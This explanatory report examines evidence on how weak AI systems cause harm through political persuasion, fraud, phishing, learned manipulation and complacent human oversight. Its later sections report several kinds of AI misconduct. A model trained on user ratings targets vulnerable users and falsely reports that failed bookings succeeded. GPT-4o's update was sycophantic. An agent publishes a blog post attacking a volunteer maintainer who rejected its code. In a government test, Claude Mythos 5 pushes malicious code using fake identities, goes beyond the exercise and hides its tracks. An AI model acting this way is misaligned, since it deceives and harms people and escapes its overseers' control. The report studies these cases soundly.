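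This benchmark cannot show whether they have become much more persuasive than small models, because it did not include any small models. Its 20 points also cannot be compared with the small Llama's 9, because Chen and colleagues counted the people who said yes, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged positions on a scale. The choice of measure makes a large difference. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment on a different policy in which a single conversation moved people by about 12% of the length of the scale. When answers were counted as yes or no, the same conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points.

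Small models may be able to persuade people as well as larger ones do. Among the commercial models in the UK experiments, size had no reliable relation to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points. The two are probably the same size, so the difference comes from how OpenAI trained them, and developers can train small models too. It is less clear what they should train for. When Chen and colleagues reused the instruction to supply facts, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points.

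### Outside the paid survey

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot has to find a chance to bring up the topic itself. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups for the next eight weeks. The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

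The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, which may well be chance, and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points.

The main difficulty was getting the subject into the conversation. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added features to the service that steered users towards economics. Even so, 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the message. Those who did see it changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. On average, the hidden-persuasion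 group also rated its chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A blunter company might have had more effect, but with a greater risk of being discovered. But users were paid for having at least ten conversations a week, which gave this chatbot more chances to influence them than most would get. It also ran on strong models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the result cannot be explained by the model being weak.

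The difficulty of reaching an audience limits weak models more than any lack of eloquence. If a company's chatbot reached a third of the electorate and shifted 1% of those users' votes, it would change the result by a third of a percentage point, enough to decide a very close election. Someone with a laptop and a free model has no such audience, and would have to find people willing to argue about politics with an unknown chatbot for nine minutes, or pass it off as a person on social media, which these experiments did not test. A swindler has an easier task because he needs to convince only a few people.

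### Opinions, actions and rivals

A changed opinion may also not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had frontier models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions under their own names. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Supplying facts changed opinions effectively but was the least effective of eight methods for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

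An effect of 9 points on an opinion scale is therefore a poor basis for predicting behaviour, and may understate or overstate how much people's actions change. A model that changes few minds could still get supporters to act. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and these participants were also paid to listen. Preferences between candidates may also be harder to shift than views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

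In a real campaign, both sides would have chatbots, but none of these experiments tested two opposing chatbots on the same person. If any campaign can afford a persuasive model, the effects should partly cancel out, unless one side controls the services that people use. The inaccuracies would not cancel out. If both chatbots get a fifth of their claims wrong, a voter can end up with the same opinion as before but more false beliefs.

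### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in the journal *Science* that conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a larger change than their own open conversation produced on basic income, an issue they picked because few people feel strongly about it.

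The benefit faces the same obstacle as the harm, which is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue otherwise, and outside a study nobody pays them to. The chatbot also needs instructions to argue. In the delusional conversations, users spent hours talking to GPT-4o, a model of the same general kind, and it often agreed with them even though it could have offered plenty of contrary evidence.

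## How much does AI add to fraud and impersonation?

Weak AI systems are more likely to do harm through fraud than through politics, because a swindler needs to convince only a few people. But fraud was already very profitable before language models existed, and swindlers' use of AI does not show that they steal more because of it, since they may only be using it to save labour.

### The stages of a confidence fraud

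In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a confidence fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these frauds from compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders: 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They also spoke to five victims.

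They call the stages hook, line and sinker. During the hook, workers send out "wrong number" texts in bulk or start conversations on dating apps. They ask about the target's job, family and experience with investments, and drop anyone who has little money or keeps doubting them. During the line, a worker writes to the target for weeks or months as an invented character. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade the gang chose because most men would not ask about it in detail. During the sinker, a senior colleague takes over and brings the victim to a fake trading platform, which displays large profits and may pay out a small one. The victim deposits more, and when he tries to withdraw it, the gang invents fees.

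Language models help with the writing in the first two stages. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers paste in a rough draft for the model to polish or translate, or paste in the victim's latest messages and copy its suggested reply. For the occasional video call, they use software that replaces their own faces with the character's.

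Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, suits frauds in which the scammer doesn't spend weeks building the victim's trust. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from victims of internet crime, describes callers who imitate a grandchild or another relative in distress. The victim already trusts the person who seems to be speaking, so the caller can ask for money at once.

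One division of a scam operation in Myanmar had about 300 staff, and 87% of them worked on contacting victims (the "hook") and building their trust (the "line"), mostly through scripted text conversations. A language model might do this work, but the figure comes from a single division and counts workers rather than money. The other 13% included the people who got victims to hand over their money (the "sinker"), a stage insiders considered too important to leave to a machine. No insider described a gang that had automated all of the line. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model billed by the message.

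### A week of messages from a person and a machine

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could carry on the scam conversation by itself. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform.

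The program succeeded with 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners succeeded with 18%. Volunteers also trusted the program more and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer described its company as "almost addictive". When the program forgot a volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the apology.

But only 22 people completed the trial, so 46% is about ten people and 18% is four. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people obeyed both the human partner and the program. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the program, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, compared with about 18% if none of them did.

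The human partners were also a weak comparison. They were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular duties. A scam worker with months of practice, whose bosses threaten violence if he misses his quota, might well do better. The program recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

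Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the program delayed its answers, added typing errors, broke long replies into several messages, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Its underlying models were among the best available in early 2025. The trial is therefore some evidence that a carefully built system can keep up a false friendship for a week with people who have agreed to chat, but it is no evidence that a small free model could.

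### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a message from a trusted sender to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. It is short enough for a language model to write in full, and researchers can count how many people fall for it.

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, which took place at a Texas university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails based on the same three pretexts, and the university's security team sent one email to each of 9,129 employees.

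| Pretext | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor wants information about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Staff can reserve glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| A colleague offers remote work | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

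GPT-4's emails drew about as many clicks overall as the professional's, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 did clearly better only on the eclipse, but that result comes from a single email by each writer. The pretext mattered much more than the author, since an email purporting to be from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as a job offer.

The emails also came from internal addresses, and the security team let them past the university's filters, which are advantages that a language model doesn't provide. Thirty-four employees later explained why they had entered data, and they gave the internal address an average score of 4.77 out of 5 as a reason for trusting the email. A real attacker would have to take over somebody's account first or do without the internal address.

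Tailored emails can be much more effective. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that AI had produced without human help, compared with 12% for the control emails. Emails by human experts also got 54%, so AI again matched skilled people, but using experts to target a large audience would cost far more.

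Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Less than 5% of the emails led to a click. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI did better than a human scammer would have. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

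The most recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), measured only what people said they would do. GPT-4o wrote emails tailored to 180 US workers, who knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. When GPT-4o was given only the participant's workplace, participants chose "open the link" for 31.9% of the emails. When it was also given their name, job title, duties and a project they shared with a coworker, the figure rose to 43.0%. People who know that every email is fake can't easily predict what they would do when busy at work, so neither figure estimates real click rates.

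Participants said that accurate details made an email more believable, but a wrong one could reveal it as fake. One participant who never writes lesson plans, for example, received a request to bring them. The participants had supplied the details themselves, while an attacker would have to find them and would get some wrong. Even so, personal details seem to matter more in phishing than in political persuasion, where tailoring added almost nothing. Whether to follow a link to a "shared project" depends on who sent it, whereas an argument about carbon emissions is equally good whoever makes it.

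### When an attempt pays

If AI writes about as well as a professional, it mainly lowers the cost of attempting fraud. An attempt is profitable on average when the success rate multiplied by the takings from a success is greater than the cost of the attempt. The break-even success rate is therefore the cost divided by the takings.

A system that is bad at deceiving people can still be profitable if it is cheap enough, which is the best economic argument that weak systems matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud fools one person in 2,000 and each success brings in $500. At $5 per attempt, 2,000 attempts cost $10,000, so the swindler loses $9,500. At 5 cents per attempt, they cost $100, and the swindler keeps $400. To break even, the swindler needs one success in 100 attempts at $5 each, but only one in 10,000 at 5 cents each.

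Cheap attempts also make poorer people profitable targets. At 5 cents an attempt, a fraud that takes only $50 from each victim breaks even with one success in 1,000. The scam compounds drop poorer people early because this type of fraud takes so much labour. If AI could do that work for pennies, the compounds would have less reason to drop them.

However, the cost of an attempt includes everything the swindler must do before the money arrives. Suppose that the opening message costs 5 cents, one person in 50 replies, and each reply leads to $20 worth of conversation by a paid worker. The conversations add 40 cents per message sent, which brings the total to 45 cents. To break even, the fraud then needs one success in about 1,100 attempts, instead of one in 10,000 if the message were the only cost. Almost all of the remaining cost is human labour. The gangs also have to buy identity documents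 for their dating profiles, at $70 to $100 each, and launder what they steal, and better text reduces neither expense.

Gressel and colleagues expect the gangs to automate fully as models get cheaper and police raids make compounds harder to run. That seems plausible, since a gang running an open model on its own computers wouldn't pay a charge for each message. But the success rate might fall as more swindlers approach the same people and make them warier.

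### What the recorded losses show

In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (about 2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the losses. The table shows how the AI-related share varied between some of the main types of fraud. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier, or takes over their email account, to get a payment sent to the wrong place.

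| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

These figures probably understate how often criminals use AI, because victims often can't tell. If a worker in Myanmar has ChatGPT translate his messages, the victim sees only good English. The size of total investment losses is not evidence of this, although the FBI infers from it that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI would be just as wide if most of the frauds had used no AI. The interviews with insiders are better evidence. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of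 the losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which it says comes largely from Southeast Asian syndicates that use forced labour. If the 34 insiders who used ChatGPT every day are at all typical, AI played some part in much of that sum.

The count may also include frauds committed without AI. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, which would presumably include a complaint about someone who sold shares in a fake AI company without using AI to do it.

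Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud wouldn't show how much AI had added, because many of the frauds would have happened anyway. Suppose AI played a part in the whole $7.2 billion. It added about $660 million to the losses if it increased the gangs' takings by a tenth, but almost nothing if it only saved them the cost of some translators.

The trend in reported losses does not show how much AI adds to fraud either. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Between 2022 and 2025 they rose by about 27% a year. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth, and losses might have risen more slowly after 2022 without AI. But the totals show no jump that could be attributed to language models. The FBI did not track mentions of AI in earlier years, so there is not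 yet a trend in those mentions to examine.

### The Arup video call

Fraud against a company can succeed by deceiving one employee who has the authority to make payments. In January 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) this way. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first. He then joined a video call with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake, according to police (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). He put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week.

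The deception was relatively crude, because the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings of the people they imitated. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* explains that the employee and the fraudster did not interact during the meeting. The fraudster gave his instructions, ended the call on a pretext and sent the rest by instant message. Software that copies faces and voices is a narrow learned system, and here it did not have to respond to anyone, so a question from the employee might have exposed the fraud.

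None of these accounts mentions a written company rule that the employee followed. He seems to have relied on two ordinary customs, that finance staff carry out the chief financial officer's instructions and that seeing and hearing someone is enough to identify them. He did not check the request by contacting headquarters through a phone number or address that Arup already had. The Macao government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* says that employees discovered the fraud only when they later contacted headquarters.

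Requiring a second approval might not have prevented the loss, because a second approver on the same call would have seen the same fake colleagues. The second approver would have helped only by checking the request through a channel the fraudster had not chosen. Payment delays and staff training are other possible defences.

AI's contribution is clearer in this case than in the FBI's totals, because the message alone had left the employee suspicious and the video overcame his doubts. But impersonating executives by email was already profitable, and most of these frauds still seem to be carried out without such videos. Of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise that the FBI received in 2025, only 135 mentioned AI. Hong Kong authorities recorded just three deepfake video frauds between 2023 and the middle of 2024.

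## Can a system learn to exploit people when nobody intends it?

When someone uses a language model for fraud, that person chooses the victims and the lies, and the model only helps to write them. A system can also learn to exploit people without anyone making those choices. Engineers reward it for a response they can measure, such as clicks, ratings or a finished task, and keep adjusting it towards whatever raised the reward. If flattery raises the reward, the adjusted system will flatter people more. In principle, quite a simple system can learn to exploit people this way, because it needs only many attempts and a record of how people responded, not a theory of human psychology or a concept of flattery.

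### How a ranking system comes to favour anger

The simplest case is a social media feed. A narrow learned system predicts how likely a user is to react to each available post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Suppose it has two posts about a playground and predicts these reactions from every 1,000 people who see each one.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Score if an angry reaction counts as 1 like | Score if it counts as 5 likes |
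|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the repaired playground | 80 | 4 | 84 | 100 |
| A claim that the council stole the playground money | 30 | 20 | 50 | 130 |

The photographs rank first if a like and an angry reaction count equally. The accusation ranks first if an angry reaction is worth more than about 3.1 likes, as it is when the weight is five. The score doesn't measure whether the council stole anything or whether readers were glad to have seen the post. People who write posts will also notice which ones are widely read, and some will write more accusations.

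In 2017, Facebook began counting an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when deciding which posts to promote, according to internal documents described in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company wanted to promote posts that people cared about, but its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In 2020, three years after introducing the weighting, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

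If users like angry posts, a system that shows them more is serving them rather than exploiting them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's (now X's) ranking system chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts that the system chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the system's choices overall, but not its political ones. Their clicks were therefore a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics. However, the system added only modestly to the anger already present in the chronological feed.

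### Do feeds change political attitudes?

The best-known evidence that social media feeds have little effect on political attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes, including their hostility towards the other party, did not differ detectably from those of users who kept the normal feed. In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

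Later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

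The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how prominent the hostile posts were, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, some with opposing effects. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. Hostile posts could therefore have an effect on Facebook too that did not show up in that comparison.

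Whether an experiment turns the algorithm on or off may also matter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been reading a chronological feed, turning the algorithm on made opinions more conservative on several current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Turning it off had no comparable effect on those who already used it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The Meta experiments only turned the algorithm off, for people who had mostly used it for years, so they could have missed an effect it had already had on them.

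The sites and the years also differ. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in a letter to the journal *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during its experiment, so the normal feed may have contained less misinformation than usual. The conservative shift on X may not have come from learning from clicks, because a company can also favour certain content on purpose.

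The evidence suggests that ranking systems learn to promote hostility, and that this shifts how people feel about their political opponents by two points out of 100. That is a small effect for any one person, but these systems select what billions of people read. The effect is also uncertain, since Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

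A language model writes its own text, whereas a ranking system can only choose among posts that people have written. Training a language model on approval can therefore lead it to say things to a user that no person would have said to them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is well below human-level ability. It played roles such as therapist or booking assistant in conversations with users simulated by another language model. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model to produce more like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

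The model learned to manipulate users. Acting as a therapist, it encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, and in one example it advised a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. Acting as a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then had only a small minority of users reward manipulation with a high rating. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly towards nearly everyone else. This makes the fault hard to find, because a tester who draws 50 conversations at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal the problem reliably. Using another model to remove manipulative conversations from the training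 data helped in some cases, but in others the trained model manipulated users more subtly.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a weak model can learn exploitation nobody asked for. A model with no more than 8 billion parameters learned to target vulnerable users. The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided how a vulnerable user would respond, and a simulated addict who rates bad advice highly may be easier to find and please than a real one. The training also relied on user ratings with few other checks, which a careful company would avoid.

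### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI took less care than it intended with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

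OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on users' approval, which flattery can win.

In this case, a defence worked within days because the flattery was blatant and hundreds of millions of people used the product. Milder flattery doesn't get this response, and some users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o despite its known faults.

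### What flattery does to judgement

Several experiments suggest that flattery makes people more certain and less willing to admit fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version were more convinced afterward that they had been right, and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

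A company that trained its model on user approval would collect ratings like those. A user who enjoys a bad answer rates it highly, the next version of the model gives more such answers, and neither the user nor the company notices anything wrong.

Flattery has a similar effect on political views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed subjects such as gun control with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them. The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, yet people tended to see these chatbots as unbiased. The praise made the conversation enjoyable, but the change in opinion came mainly from one-sided facts, which can mislead even when they are true. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which the most effective instruction was to supply facts.

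The researchers in these experiments generally told the chatbots to flatter, so the results don't show whether an ordinary chatbot does the same damage. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the numbers go up by two, when the rule is only that they go up. Further examples such as 8, 10, 12 fit the guess, so they make the person more confident but cannot reveal the mistake. Among 557 participants, an ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one told to flatter. People who received random examples of the true rule discovered it five times as often.

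All these effects appeared immediately after short conversations, and most were in how people answered questions rather than in what they did. Nobody has shown that a year of mild flattery ruins friendships or judgement. But a system doesn't have to be clever to have these effects, because agreeing with people is easier than persuading them.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Agents can also act against a person who keeps them from finishing a task. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the code down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh adds in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had set this task aside so that beginners could learn from it.

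The agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. Shambaugh took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the maintainers later concluded that the improvement was not worth having. But Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his own account of what happened. He was also an unusually well-prepared target, with the time and knowledge to publish a reply the same day.

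It is unclear how much the agent acted on its own. Its operator came forward anonymously and, in a message Shambaugh published, denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When told of a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh found that the post appeared 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, which is consistent with an agent running unattended but does not rule out an earlier instruction to retaliate. Slashdot reports that he puts the chance that a human was pretending to be the AI at 5%.

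Even if the operator's account is true, this is only partly a case of learned exploitation. The Decoder reports that the agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Those instructions, combined with access to a blog, steered the agent toward public quarrels, though not toward Shambaugh in particular. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the case provides little evidence of how capable a system must be to write such an attack.

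### Fake accounts in a government test

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI had given several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts, including 10 in which an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 attempts.

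In the worst incident, Mythos 5 had failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. It noticed that a computer in the simulated network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then looked for a project that it believed the computer downloaded software from (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The project belonged to people unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to it, created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

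The model had not been told either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In a number of attempts, a mistake in the instructions also implied that no permitted solution existed. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some attempts with adequate instructions.

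The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might have been mistaken about whether they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this explanation in AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident in a simulation, adding increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking, even in cases where it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Whenever it reasoned badly, it reached the conclusion that let it continue. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

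The most likely cause is a version of the mechanism that produces flattery, in which training rewards the model for finishing a task instead of for winning a user's approval. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they call their evidence indirect.

People have successfully exploited the same weakness that Mythos 5 tried to exploit. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a small program included in many computer systems, to accept help. The helper later planted a backdoor, which an engineer found by luck in 2024.

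But Mythos 5 was a frontier agent, so its behaviour is evidence that the tactic exists, not that a weak system could carry it out. The attack required finding a relevant project, writing plausible code, getting past GitHub's checks on new accounts and maintaining several false identities. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of attempts, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, an earlier, less able Anthropic model. When Opus 4.8 held back, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles rather than potential harm. Newer Anthropic models hardly ever went through with the attack, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing them. A small model with the same reward would meet the practical obstacles much sooner, but telling users they are right takes very little ability.

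## Why do people who supervise a machine stop checking it?

A machine that people supervise can do harm with less ability than a chatbot needs to write flattery that users like, because the machine's errors get through once its supervisors stop looking for them. Sometimes supervisors check too seldom (automation complacency), and sometimes they follow the machine's advice over better evidence (automation bias). The founding research mostly dates from the 1980s and 1990s and concerns simple control systems and scripted software, so it is unusually good evidence about weak systems.

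### The job that automation leaves behind

Engineers often automate a process because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) notes that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them alert either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

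Even an alert operator cannot make some checks. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", judging whether the results look acceptable when the company installed the computer because it did not trust human judgement on the matter.

Taking over from the machine is also hard. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, is out of practice, and faces a process that is already behaving abnormally. The automatic controls may have hidden a slow fault by compensating for it until they no longer could. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need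 the greatest investment in operator training.

### The flight experiments

Bainbridge argued from earlier research and industrial practice, while Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested directly how automation affects monitoring. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the routine missed. They caught about 33% of them when the routine's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges detected faults very efficiently under both conditions, so the others were able to see the faults but had turned their attention to steering and fuel.

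In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students use a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 such events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

The aid also gave six false instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They knew that the aid could be wrong, and even thought it less reliable than it was. They also knew that the gauges and map on another part of the same screen were always right, so they could have caught the errors by looking there.

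Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, nor adding a second crew member to help monitor. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before, because an instruction gives a person something to check, while nothing prompts them to look when the aid misses an event.

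Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People with several things to do give less attention to a reliable machine because it seldom needs it. They can do this without deciding to trust the machine. Some even look at evidence that contradicts the machine and fail to take it in. According to the review, both experts and novices are susceptible, and simple practice does not cure complacency.

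### How a better machine can let more errors through

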